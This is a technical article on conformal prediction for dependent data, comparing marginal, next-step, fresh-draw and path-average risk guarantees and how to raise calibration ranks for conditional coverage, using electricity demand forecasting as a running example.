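# Conditional and marginal risk guarantees for prediction sets learned from dependent data

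## Prediction sets, calibration and dependent data

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. For example, a grid operator's model might forecast electricity demand of 5,200 megawatts between six and seven tomorrow evening. Before she books reserve generation, she wants to know how far off that forecast may be. A 90% prediction interval might run from 5,020 to 5,380 megawatts, and nine in ten such intervals should contain the actual demand. The probability that a set contains the true answer is its coverage. Its risk is usually the probability of a miss, which is one minus the coverage, but risk can also mean the expected value of another loss.

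Many forecasting models output a range directly, with no guarantee that it will contain the true value as often as stated. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes a comparison by Kath and Ziel on electricity prices, in which 90% intervals from quantile regression averaging, an established forecasting technique, covered only 80.9% of the prices. Intervals from conformal prediction covered between 89.5% and 90.3%, but were wider.

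Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on. The method sets the size of the interval from a model's errors on past data, and its guarantee requires an assumption about how past and future errors are related. Independent data satisfy this assumption, but hourly demand does not, because demand at seven depends on demand at six. For such data, one has to work out again what can be guaranteed, and whether the guarantee applies to an average over all the training sequences the operator might have observed or to the single one she did observe. A training sequence here is all the data, in order, used to build the model and the set.

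### Split conformal calibration

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, uses one part of the data to fit the model and another to set the size of the interval. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) lays out the steps roughly as follows.

1. Fit a model on the first part of the data, then freeze it.
2. Choose a score, a number that grows as a candidate answer fits the model's prediction worse. For a demand forecast the usual score is the absolute error, the distance between the candidate and the forecast.
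3. Compute the score of each of n held-out observations, none of which went into the fitting.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the miss probability that the user tolerates, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For a new input, the prediction set then consists of every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold. Suppose the operator holds out 99 observations and accepts a miss probability of α = 0.1. The rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the ninetieth smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 180 megawatts, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 180, which gives the example's range of 5,020 to 5,380.

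Other scores give sets of other shapes. Dividing the error by an estimate of how noisy the hour is makes the interval wide at volatile times and narrow at quiet ones. In classification, the score can be minus the probability that the model assigns to a label, and the set then contains every label whose probability is above some threshold. Angelopoulos and his co-authors call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, but it doesn't affect whether the coverage guarantee holds. With a poor model and a badly chosen score, the sets still cover at the stated rate but are too large to be of much use.

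### Why the rank gives the coverage

To prove this, we list the 99 calibration scores and put the new score, that of the true answer to the new input, last. We assume that these 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered, and, for simplicity, that no two are equal. The largest score is then equally likely to be in any position, so it is last with probability 1/100. The same is true of the second largest and every other rank, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

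The threshold is the ninetieth smallest of the 99 old scores. If the new score ranks ninetieth or lower among all hundred, at most 89 old scores lie below it, so it falls under the threshold and the set contains the true answer. At any higher rank, at least 90 old scores lie below it, and the set does not contain the true answer. Coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. In general, with n old scores and a target coverage of 1−α, coverage is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise coverage.

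Omitting the "+1" from the rank is an easy mistake that can noticeably reduce coverage. With 20 calibration scores, an ordinary 90% quantile is the eighteenth smallest, which by the same argument covers 18/21, or 85.7%. The correct rank is 19, which covers 90.5%. With eight scores the formula gives rank nine, which does not exist, so the only valid interval is the whole real line. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine scores. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen software packages on independent data, for which the guarantee has to hold, and found two forecasting libraries whose nominal 90% intervals covered 63% under the default setting of two calibration windows. If each window supplies one score for a given forecast horizon, coverage this low is expected, because even the larger of two scores covers only two times in three.

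The 90% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a fresh calibration sample, a newly computed threshold and a new observation. The prediction set contains the new observation in at least 90% of these repetitions, but the set computed from one particular sample of 99 may cover somewhat more or less often than that. The 90% is also an average over inputs. If three quarters of the hours are quiet and the interval covers 97% of them, it can cover as few as 69% of the busy hours and still reach 90% overall, so the overall figure gives little assurance to an operator who books reserves for the evening peak.

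*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the guarantee from misses to any loss that has an upper bound B and never increases as the set grows. The method adds one imaginary loss of B to the n calibration losses and chooses the smallest set size at which these n+1 losses average at most α. The expected loss on the new observation is then at most α. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) allows losses that increase as the set grows, but requires the chosen size to be stable when one observation is removed from the data.

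### Independent, exchangeable, stationary and mixing data

Repeated tosses of a fair coin are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each toss has the same distribution and knowing some tosses does not help predict the others. Independent and identically distributed data are always exchangeable.

Exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable because any two orderings of the same results are equally probable. But they are not independent, since the first toss lands heads with probability 0.5, while after one head the probability of a second is 0.68. The first head makes it more likely that the coin is the 80% one. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like this example,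 as if someone had first drawn a distribution at random and then sampled from it independently. The rank argument requires only exchangeability, so it still holds when the data are dependent in this way.

A sequence is stationary if any stretch of it has the same joint distribution wherever it begins. The standard example is an autoregression, in which each value equals a fixed multiple of the previous one plus fresh noise. If the hourly errors of the demand forecast follow this model with a multiple of 0.9, they all have the same distribution, but the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring errors and 0.35 between errors ten hours apart. The series is therefore not exchangeable, because every pair in an exchangeable sequence has the same correlation. Real series may not be stationary either. Demand drifts as a city grows, and a heatwave can shift the errors of a model that fitted last year's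 summer well.

Stationarity alone puts no limit on how long the past goes on influencing the future. The coin of unknown bias is stationary too, and its influence never fades. The usual way to express fading dependence is the β-mixing coefficient. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, define it as follows. Take everything up to the present and everything from τ steps later onwards. Compare their actual joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent of each other. The coefficient β(τ) is the total-variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that they assign to any single event. It is 0 under independence and never more than 1, and a series is β-mixing if β(τ) falls to 0 as the gap τ grows. (Some authors count only the observations left out between the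 two blocks, which shifts τ by one.)

Suppose forecast errors come in two regimes, high and low, and each hour the regime persists with probability 0.95. The regime τ hours later is the same as now with probability 0.5 + 0.9^τ/2, and β(τ) is 0.9^τ/2. That is 0.45 after one hour and 0.17 after ten, and it first drops below 0.01 after 38 hours. The mixing time is the gap at which β(τ) reaches a small tolerance like this, so it measures how long one has to wait before the past is nearly useless for predicting what comes next. A year of hourly data holds 8,760 observations but only about 230 stretches of 38 hours, which helps explain why dependent data carry less information than the same number of independent observations. For the coin of unknown bias, β(τ) stays at 0.5 for every gap, because a long run of past tosses identifies the coin and so does a long run of future ones.

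Oliveira and his co-authors note that the coefficients decay exponentially fast for many common models, including autoregressions and well-behaved Markov chains. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, give an exception, an autoregression that halves the previous value and adds the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. Values ten steps apart have a correlation below 0.001, yet β(τ) equals 1 at every gap. This is because the current value, written in binary, lists every past toss in order, so a later value determines all earlier ones exactly. Autoregressions therefore need some condition on the noise, such as a smooth density, to ensure mixing. A large β(τ) also does not prove that a prediction set will have poor coverage, because the distance reflects any dependence on the past, even if it is irrelevant to the size of the errors.

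### Where the rank argument fails

The scores in a stationary series all have the same marginal distribution, so that part of the proof still holds. But the claim that the new score is equally likely to have any rank fails, because the new score always comes right after the most recent calibration scores, and order in time matters when the series is dependent.

An extreme case shows how much the test score's place at the end of the series can matter. Let the score keep its sign, actual demand minus forecast, so that the prediction set is a ceiling on demand. With nine calibration scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the nine, and under exchangeability the tenth score exceeds it with probability 10%. Now let the scores follow a stationary autoregression with normally distributed noise and a coefficient very close to 1. Over ten consecutive hours, such a series moves almost like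 a random walk, which is more likely to reach its maximum at either end of the stretch than in the middle. In a random walk, the tenth value is the highest of the ten with probability 48,620/262,144, or 18.5%, against 6.7% for the fifth. The ceiling therefore fails nearly twice as often as intended, even though the rank is computed correctly.

Fitting the model causes a second difficulty. Barber and Pananjady (2025) point out in *Predictive inference for time series* that when the calibration block directly follows the training block, the first few calibration scores may depend strongly on the fitted model, while the later ones and the new score depend on it much less. Forecasts that use recent observations cause a third difficulty. If the forecast for each hour is the demand of the hour before, the scores for six and seven o'clock both involve demand at six, so the scores are dependent even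 if demand is independent from hour to hour.

Oliveira and his co-authors drop the "+1" from the rank because, under dependence, no obvious correction restores the exact guarantee. Dependence also makes "the risk" of a set ambiguous, because the probability of a miss may differ between the next hour and a freshly drawn hour.

Split conformal prediction still often does well on time series in practice, and a simulation by Barber and Pananjady suggests why. They gave the method the true regression function, so that the scores were pure noise, and made each noise term the sum of the latest t+1 draws from a normal distribution. Noise terms more than t steps apart share no draws and are therefore independent. The 90% intervals had 90% coverage at t = 0 and lower coverage at every other t they tried. But the shortfall looked proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration scores, so ten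 times as much calibration data would make it about a tenth as large.

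## Choosing which risk the guarantee should bound

When data are dependent, the risk for the next hour can differ from the risk for a freshly drawn hour, and both can differ from the average risk over training sequences. A bound on one can leave the others almost unrestricted, so the operator should decide which risk matters to her before she picks a method.

### Marginal, next-step and fresh-draw risk

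Let D be the training sequence and C the rule learned from it, so that C(x) is the prediction set for an input x. Let (X, Y) be the next input in the series and its true answer. Let (X′, Y′) be an input and answer that have the same distribution as any single observation in the series but are independent of D. The risks are

- marginal risk: P(Y ∉ C(X))
- next-step risk: P(Y ∉ C(X) | D)
- fresh-draw risk: P(Y′ ∉ C(X′) | D)

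where ∉ means "is not in" and the bar means "given". For a loss other than a miss, the expected loss takes the place of the probability.

The marginal risk is a single number, because it averages over the training sequence D as well as the new observation. The next-step and fresh-draw risks depend on the D that the operator observed. D affects the next-step risk both by determining the set and by changing what is likely to happen in the next hour, but it affects the fresh-draw risk only through the set.

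The next-step risk, averaged over all training sequences, equals the marginal risk. This follows from the tower property of conditional expectation, which says that averaging a conditional probability over everything it is conditional on gives the unconditional probability. Suppose four nights in five are calm, and the interval misses the next hour's demand with probability 5% after a calm night and 30% after a stormy one. The marginal risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The property requires no assumption about dependence and holds even if demand drifts.

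The fresh-draw risk needs a stationary series, since otherwise there is no single distribution to draw from. Its mean over training sequences is P(Y′ ∉ C(X′)), which differs from the marginal risk by at most β(1), the mixing coefficient for neighbouring observations. For the two-regime forecast errors described earlier, β(1) is 0.45, so the bound allows a large difference.

Leaving a gap can make the mixing term smaller. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, compare a predictor trained on all of D with one trained without the last b observations. The mean next-step error of the first and the mean fresh-draw error of the second differ by at most bκ + β(b)M, where M is the largest possible loss and κ is the most that changing one training observation can change the loss at any point. A longer gap reduces β(b) but discards more data.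 The bound is useful for smooth losses but has to be adapted for prediction sets, where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. For that loss κ is 1, because even a small change in the threshold switches any score between its old and new positions from a hit to a miss or the reverse.

### With independent data the risks agree but the guarantees differ

If the data are independent, the next observation has the same distribution as a fresh draw, whatever D was. The next-step and fresh-draw risks are therefore equal for every training sequence, and the marginal risk is their common value averaged over training sequences. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, note that this is why learning theorists working with independent data never had to choose between the two.

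A guarantee still has to specify whether it bounds the mean of this common risk or the risk itself. Write R(D) for the risk after training on D. A marginal guarantee at 10% requires only that R(D) average at most 10% over training sequences. A conditional guarantee requires

P(R(D) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

so that the risk is at most ε for all but a fraction δ of training sequences. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls a method with this property (ε, δ)-valid, and Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, calls the statement a calibration-conditional certificate.

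A bound on the mean is much weaker. A method could produce a set with perfect coverage from nine training sequences in ten and a set that always misses from the tenth. Its marginal risk would be exactly 10%, but an operator with the tenth sequence would have a useless set and no warning of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this can happen with independent data in full conformal prediction, which uses the same data for fitting and calibration. For any continuous distribution of inputs, they construct a score with which close to a fraction α of training sets give zero coverage, although the marginal guarantee still holds. The score is artificial, and split conformal prediction avoids the problem when the data are independent, but the example shows that a marginal guarantee does not imply a conditional one.

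A bound on the conditional risk that holds with high probability over training sequences also implies a bound on the marginal risk. If the risk is at most 8% for 98% of training sequences, and at most 100% for the rest, then the marginal risk is at most 0.98 × 8% + 2%, or 9.84%.

### A sequence of identical scores

Dependence can make the risks themselves differ. Suppose each meter in a batch has a fixed error, and these errors are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 megawatt. The operator calibrates on readings from one meter, using the error as the score. All her calibration scores then equal a single uniform draw S, so the threshold is also S, whichever rank she uses to set it.

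The next reading comes from the same meter, so its score is again S. This equals the threshold, so the set contains the true answer. The next-step risk is therefore 0 for every training sequence, and so is the marginal risk. A fresh draw instead comes from another meter, whose error S′ exceeds S with probability 1 − S. If S is 0.2, the fresh-draw risk is 80%. The mean fresh-draw risk over all meters is 1/2.

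These scores are exchangeable, so the rank argument applies and the marginal guarantee is correct, but it gives no information about other meters. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability is enough for their marginal guarantees, but that their guarantees for a particular calibration sample assume independence because the quantile of the calibration scores must approach the quantile of the whole distribution. Here it never does, because a million copies of S give no more information about the batch than one copy.

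The result does not depend on exact ties. In the earlier example, the demand ceiling comes from nine scores that move almost like a random walk. These scores lie close together compared with the spread of their stationary distribution, so an independent draw exceeds all nine about half the time. A user promised a risk of 10% could thus face a marginal risk of 18.5% and a mean fresh-draw risk of nearly 50%.

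Any useful bound on the fresh-draw risk therefore needs an assumption that excludes such sequences. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, states error bounds for dependent data that have the same form as the classical ones for independent data and require no mixing condition. These bounds cannot hold as stated. If every label in a sequence of 10,000 repeats the result of one fair coin toss, the classifier that always answers "heads" has a risk of 1/2. The bound implies that, with probability 90%, its training error is at most about 0.05 below this risk. But the toss lands heads half the time, and the training error is then 0.

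Shalizi and Kontorovich would question whether the operator should worry about the other meters. They give the example of a process that produces either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability, and argue that a learner should care about the future of the sequence that supplied the training data, not about averages over "inaccessible alternative dynamical systems". They are right if the operator keeps the meter she calibrated on, and her long-run risk is then 0. But if she calibrates one meter and ships the interval with the whole batch, the other meters are accessible, and her customers will experience the average risk of 50%.

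The conflict disappears for ergodic series, which are stationary series that do not arise from a random choice among different stationary ones. Every β-mixing series is ergodic. For an ergodic series, the expected losses at future steps, given the observed past, have a long-run average equal to the expected loss under the stationary distribution. The fresh-draw risk of a set that no longer changes therefore equals the fraction of hours it will miss in the long run.

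### An interval that ignores the last error

The series in the meter example never mixes, but the risks can also differ greatly in series that mix quickly. Suppose the standardised forecast errors follow an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, unit variance and normal noise, so that the noise has a standard deviation of √0.19, or 0.436. The operator uses the interval from −1.645 to 1.645, which contains 90% of a standard normal distribution. The interval does not depend on her observations, so its fresh-draw risk is 10% for every training sequence, and its marginal risk is also 10%.

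The next-step risk depends on the latest error. If that error was 0, the next one has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.436. The interval then extends 3.77 standard deviations to each side, so the probability of a miss is about 0.02%. After an error of 1.645, at the edge of the interval, the next one has mean 1.48, and the risk is 35%. After an error of 2, the mean is 1.8, which is outside the interval, and the risk is 64%.

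These risks average 10% over all possible latest errors, as the tower property requires. But the next-step risk exceeds 10% whenever the latest error is larger than about 1.21 in either direction, which happens in 23% of hours. The interval misses about 64% of the hours that follow a miss and only 4% of those that follow a hit, so misses cluster. If the operator pays for emergency power in every missed hour, three misses in one evening may be much worse for her than three in separate weeks, but the fresh-draw risk does not reflect this difference.

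The influence of the current error fades fairly soon. After an error of 2, the interval misses with probability 64% one hour ahead, 16% ten hours ahead and 10.3% a day ahead. The fresh-draw risk therefore describes tomorrow evening's risk well even if the operator knows the current error, but it is a poor guide to the coming hour.

An operator who knew the coefficient could do better by centring the interval on 0.9 times the latest error and extending it by 1.645 × 0.436 = 0.717 on each side. After an error of 2, the interval would run from 1.08 to 2.52. This method has a next-step risk of 10% after every possible past, and its intervals are less than half as wide as the fixed interval. A next-step guarantee therefore does not require wider sets if the past is informative and the operator knows how to use it.

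### What different authors call marginal and conditional

In conformal prediction, "marginal" coverage is averaged over both the training data and the new observation, while "training-conditional" coverage holds the training data fixed. Most of that literature assumes independent data, so there is seldom a need to specify whether the new observation is the next one in the sequence or a fresh draw.

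"Marginal" has a different meaning in learning theory. In *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes*, Zimin and Lampert (2015) define the marginal risk of a fixed predictor as its expected loss on a new observation from the marginal distribution, regardless of what came before. For a predictor learned from D, this is the fresh-draw risk, which varies with D, whereas the marginal risk of conformal prediction does not. A reader who confuses the two will mistake a bound on the average risk over training sequences for a bound on the risk of the particular predictor learned, or the reverse.

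Zimin and Lampert define the conditional risk as the expected loss on the next observation given the last d observations. For a fixed predictor, this is the fresh-draw risk when d = 0 and the next-step risk when d includes the whole sequence. For values in between, it averages the next-step risk over all pasts with the same recent history. In the autoregression, d = 1 already gives the next-step risk, because once the latest error is known, older errors give no further information about the next one.

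*Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018) calls the next-step quantity the "path-dependent" error, as opposed to the "averaged" error, and *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* (2011) calls it the "forecasting risk". Because the names vary, the safest way to identify the risk in any such paper is to check what the expectation is conditional on and whether the new observation may depend on that information.

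### The argument over conditional risk

Zimin and Lampert argue that a predictor with low marginal risk, as they define it, may do badly on the observed sequence because it has to work for all possible histories, while its user needs a prediction for only one. In their example, a self-driving car looks for pedestrians, and a classifier suited to the current conditions, which the car's recent images show, is a better choice than a single classifier that works well on average.

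They illustrate this with a simulated process that switches between four hidden states, each with its own linear rule for labelling points in a square. Across 100 randomly generated processes with 5,000 training samples each, they compared a linear classifier fitted for average performance with one fitted mainly to samples whose preceding observations resembled the most recent ones. The second classifier consistently had the lower error on the next observation, and a history of one observation was often enough for a noticeable gain. Since they designed the simulation to be difficult for other techniques, the size of the gain may not carry over to real data.

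Shalizi and Kontorovich argue against the next-step risk as a target, although Zimin and Lampert list them among the supporters of conditioning on the full history. Shalizi and Kontorovich object that the next-step risk has no single value, since it changes with the past. They also object that a learner would be chasing a "perpetually moving target" and would have to learn how the process depends on its past, which may be harder than the original problem. They prefer the long-run average along the realised sequence.

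Both sides agree that the target changes over time, and the autoregression suggests that each is partly right. The difference between 0.02% and 64% is too large to ignore in a decision about the next hour. But calculating either figure requires knowing the coefficient and the shape of the noise, which an operator who has only data must estimate. *Learning Theory for Conditional Risk Minimization* (2017) makes this difficulty more precise by giving criteria for when a learner's next-step performance can improve as data accumulate. These criteria depend on how much the conditional distributions at different times differ.

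### Coverage conditional on the input

The next-step and fresh-draw risks defined above both average over the new input X. An interval that covers quiet hours well and busy ones badly can therefore have a fresh-draw risk of 10%, and a conditional guarantee on that risk would not reveal the problem. Vovk asks separately whether a guarantee is conditional on the training set, the new input or the true label, and the possible combinations give eight notions of validity.

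Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with exchangeable data, a method can guarantee coverage within each of a few groups of inputs, such as quiet and busy hours, by computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration scores. For a continuous input, such as temperature, no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every value for every distribution unless its prediction sets are practically useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of this result, as does Vovk.

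The proof alters the true distribution so that, with probability one in a million, it produces an arbitrary pair of temperature and demand, say exactly 31.7 degrees and 9,000 megawatts. The original distribution has probability zero of producing exactly 31.7 degrees, so under the altered one demand at that temperature is always 9,000, and the set there must contain 9,000 with probability at least 90%. But a sample of 1,000 observations includes the added pair with probability at most 0.1%, so switching back to the original distribution lowers the probability that the set contains 9,000 by at most 0.1 percentage points, to no less than 89.9%. Since the added pair can be as rare as we like and its demand can be any number, the set at that temperature has infinite length with probability at least 90%.

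In time series, the new input often consists of recent observations, so the next-step risk is partly a risk conditional on the input. Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, study series in which the next value depends on the past only through the last p values, which also serve as the input. They prove a finite-sample error bound for unconditional coverage. They prove only that coverage given the latest values approaches the stated level as the series grows, assuming that the conditional distribution varies smoothly with those values. Some such assumption is unsurprising given the impossibility result, because the exact values observed today have probably never occurred before.

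Authors also differ on whether "everything observed so far" includes the new input. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, condition only on past inputs and answers. Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, also condition on the new input, because a deployed system has that input before it decides. Anyone stating a next-step guarantee should specify which definition they are using.

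### Matching the risk to the use

The marginal risk suits someone responsible for many separate deployments. Suppose a vendor installs the forecasting system at 400 utilities, each of which calibrates it on its own data. A marginal guarantee at 10% means the vendor can expect the prediction sets to miss the next hour's value at no more than 40 of them. If the utilities are independent and the risk is exactly 10%, the share of misses will typically be within 1.5 percentage points of 10%. A heatwave that hits all the utilities at once makes their misses dependent, so the share varies much more, although its mean stays the same. The guarantee offers little to any single utility, because the risk of its own set may be above 10%.

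A utility that freezes its interval and uses it for years should look at the fresh-draw risk, which for an ergodic series is the fraction of hours the interval will miss in the long run. Mohri and Rostamizadeh call this risk "somewhat less realistic" than the next-step risk because future observations depend on the training sequence, if only weakly. They note that the earlier machine-learning studies they knew of had all used it, even one about time-series prediction. Lauer prefers the fresh-draw risk when engineers fit a model to a machine offline and someone may reset the machine before using the model. The next-step risk is then irrelevant because it depends on the last state of the training run, which no longer matters.

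For a single decision with serious consequences, such as how much reserve to book for the coming hour, only the next-step risk is adequate. An operator who has just seen a standardised error of 2 needs to know how likely her interval is to miss in the next hour, and she cannot infer this from a 10% miss rate over all hours.

If the system refits its model or moves its threshold every day, there is no one set whose fresh-draw risk could be bounded for the whole year. One can instead average the next-step risks r₁, …, r_N that the system meets along the way:

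path-average risk = (r₁ + … + r_N)/N.

Xu and Lu call this the average predictable risk. It requires neither independence nor stationarity, and it equals the ordinary risk when the rule is fixed and the data are independent and identically distributed. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) likewise sums conditional risks along the realised path. The path-average risk is an average of probabilities, so it generally differs from the fraction of misses the operator counts over the same hours.

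Averaging over time has a drawback similar to that of averaging over training sequences. Suppose a system outputs the whole real line for nine hours and the empty set in the tenth, and repeats this forever. Its path-average risk over every full cycle is exactly 10%, but its sets are worthless. Liang and colleagues object to time-averaged coverage for this reason and instead add up the absolute deviations of the coverage from its target at each step. In the example, the deviation is 0.1 in each of the first nine hours and 0.9 in the tenth, an average of 0.18 per hour, so this measure detects the problem.

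| Use of the prediction set | Risk to bound | What the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate deployments, each with its own training sequence | Marginal | A few deployments with very poor sets |
| One frozen set, used for a long time | Fresh-draw | Clusters of misses when recent errors are large |
| One consequential decision about the next observation | Next-step | A high risk at later steps |
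| A system that keeps updating its model or threshold | Path-average | A high risk at particular steps, offset by very wide sets at others |

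## Independent data: from an average guarantee to one for the set in hand

With independent data, we can calculate exactly how the coverage of a calibrated set varies from one calibration sample to another, and therefore how far to raise the threshold to turn a marginal guarantee into a conditional one. Suppose for now that the operator calibrates on hours far enough apart that their errors are independent, so her set has a single risk.

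### How coverage varies between calibration samples

Let F(t) be the probability that a new score is at most t. A set contains the true answer when the new score is at or below the threshold, so its coverage is F at the threshold. If F is continuous and the model comes from separate data, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. F also preserves the order of the scores, so if the threshold is the kth smallest score, the set's coverage is the kth smallest of n independent uniform numbers.

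For that number to lie close to u, k−1 of the others must fall below u and the remaining n−k above it. The density of the coverage is therefore proportional to u^(k−1) (1−u)^(n−k), which is the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), in agreement with the rank argument, and its variance is

k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

The distribution is the same for every model, continuous score and data source. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ties between scores can only shift it upwards.

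For a 90% target and 99 scores, k is 90 and the standard deviation of the coverage is 0.030. Coverage is typically between 87% and 93%, but it is below 85% for 6% of calibration samples. With 999 scores and k = 900, the standard deviation is 0.0095, and coverage is above 88.4% for 95% of samples.

More data make the shortfalls smaller but not less frequent. The usual rank puts the mean coverage at the target, and the distribution of coverage is nearly symmetric, so roughly half of all calibrated sets fall short (46.4% with 99 scores and 48.9% with 999). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail determines how often calibration turns out badly.

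Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, counted how often coverage fell below its target in two tasks. One was to predict a vehicle's position at an intersection three seconds ahead, and the other used CASP, a regression benchmark on protein structure. In each of 500 runs, they drew 2,000 calibration points, computed prediction sets with a marginal guarantee and measured coverage on 10,000 other points. For targets of 98%, 95% and 85%, the mean coverage of the standard split conformal sets was within 0.2 percentage points of the target, but coverage was below the target in 43% to 51% of the runs. Under the Beta distribution, the expected share is 46% to 49%, and a deviation of two or three points is unremarkable with 500 runs.

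### Raising the rank

Let q be the true 90% quantile of the scores, the value that a new score stays below with probability 90%. The set falls short of 90% coverage exactly when its threshold is below q. Since the threshold is the kth smallest score, this happens exactly when at least k of the n scores are below q. The two events are identical even if the scores are dependent, but independence makes the probability easy to calculate. Each score is then below q with probability 1−α, independently of the others, so the number N of scores below q is binomial and

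P(coverage < 1−α) = P(N ≥ k), where N ~ Binomial(n, 1−α).

For a conditional guarantee, the operator chooses the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, N has a mean of 899.1 and a standard deviation of 9.5, so it reaches the usual rank of 900 almost half the time. The probability of a shortfall is 6.2% at rank 914 and 4.95% at rank 915, so for δ = 0.05 the operator uses the 915th smallest score. Her set then covers 91.5% on average. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval is about 5% wider than at rank 900.

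The correction widens the interval more when the sample is small. With 99 scores, the rank rises from 90 to 95. If the errors are normal, the interval becomes about 19% wider, so the operator's margin grows from 180 megawatts to roughly 215. The marginal guarantee needed only nine scores for a finite interval, but this one needs at least 29, because the largest of n scores is below q with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29.

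Vovk proves that the binomial condition is sufficient for any distribution and also necessary when the scores are continuous, so in that case no smaller rank gives the guarantee. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace the idea to the "tolerance limits" that Wilks and Wald studied in the 1940s, long before conformal prediction.

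Many papers use a simpler but cruder correction based on Hoeffding's inequality. By this inequality, the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls below its expected value by γ or more with probability at most exp(−2nγ²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives γ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and the operator runs ordinary split conformal prediction with α−γ in place of α. With 999 scores, γ is 0.039 and the rank is 939. With 99 scores, γ exceeds α, so the method gives no finite interval, although the exact calculation does.

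The 5% applies to each sample size separately, which is a further problem for an operator who recalibrates as her data accumulate. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, show that, under mild conditions, the usual corrections for a fixed sample size almost surely let the risk exceed α at infinitely many sample sizes. Their correction keeps the risk at or below α at every sample size at once, with probability 1−δ. It shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), and they prove that no correction that shrinks faster can give this guarantee.

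| Guarantee of 90% coverage from 999 scores, with δ = 5% where it applies | Rank of threshold | Average coverage | Extra width with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 900 | 90.0% | none |
| Conditional, exact binomial | 915 | 91.5% | 5% |
| Conditional, at every sample size at once | 935 | 93.5% | 12% |
| Conditional, Hoeffding's inequality | 939 | 93.9% | 14% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough that, at this sample size, its interval is wider than the one guaranteed for every sample size, even though Hoeffding's is guaranteed for only one.

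Lützow and colleagues also tried the binomial correction on the vehicle task with a 95% coverage target. At δ = 10%, between 9% and 12% of the standard runs fell short of the target. In theory, between 8% and 10% should, but measuring coverage on 10,000 points adds an error of about 0.2 percentage points, which can push a run that narrowly succeeds below the target. At δ = 0.0001%, no run fell short, although 500 runs are too few to verify a probability that small.

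Even this extreme level of confidence enlarged the sets only moderately. One standard method fitted the shape of an ellipse on half of the calibration points and set its size on the other half. The ellipse's average area was 5.85 with the marginal guarantee and 6.82 with the conditional one, an increase of 17%. Lützow and colleagues' own method fits shape and size together on all 2,000 points, and the area of its ellipse rose by only 11%, from 5.08 to 5.64. Its guarantee uses a similar binomial tail, but each round of discarding outliers removes as many points as the set has adjustable parameters, three for an ellipse. With more parameters, the method can become very conservative.

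Someone who needs several intervals to hold at the same time can combine their guarantees. Calafiore shows that if each set k has a risk of at most εₖ with confidence 1−δₖ, then the probability that at least one set misses its answer is at most Σεₖ, with confidence 1−Σδₖ. This holds however the sets depend on one another. Suppose the operator wants intervals for all 24 hours of a day, with a joint risk of 10% and δ = 5%, and divides both equally among the hours. Each hour then needs at least 1,479 independent calibration days, or about four years, whereas the marginal version needs 239 days.

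### Losses other than a miss

The operator may care how far demand exceeds her capacity, not only whether it does. Let the loss be the number of megawatts by which demand exceeds her ceiling, capped at 500, and suppose she tolerates an expected loss of 25. Raising the ceiling never increases this loss.

Conformal risk control adds one imaginary loss of 500 to the losses from the 999 calibration hours, so the operator picks the lowest ceiling at which the real losses average at most 24.5. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* contains a short proof that this keeps the new hour's expected loss at or below 25. If the operator already knew the new hour's demand, she could choose the lowest ceiling at which all 1,000 real losses, including the new hour's, averaged at most 25. Under exchangeability, the new hour is no different from the others, so its expected loss at that ceiling would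 be at most 25. No real loss exceeds the imaginary 500, so the ceiling she chooses without knowing the demand is at least as high, and the loss there is no greater.

This guarantee is marginal, so the expected loss at the ceiling she ends up with may be above 25.

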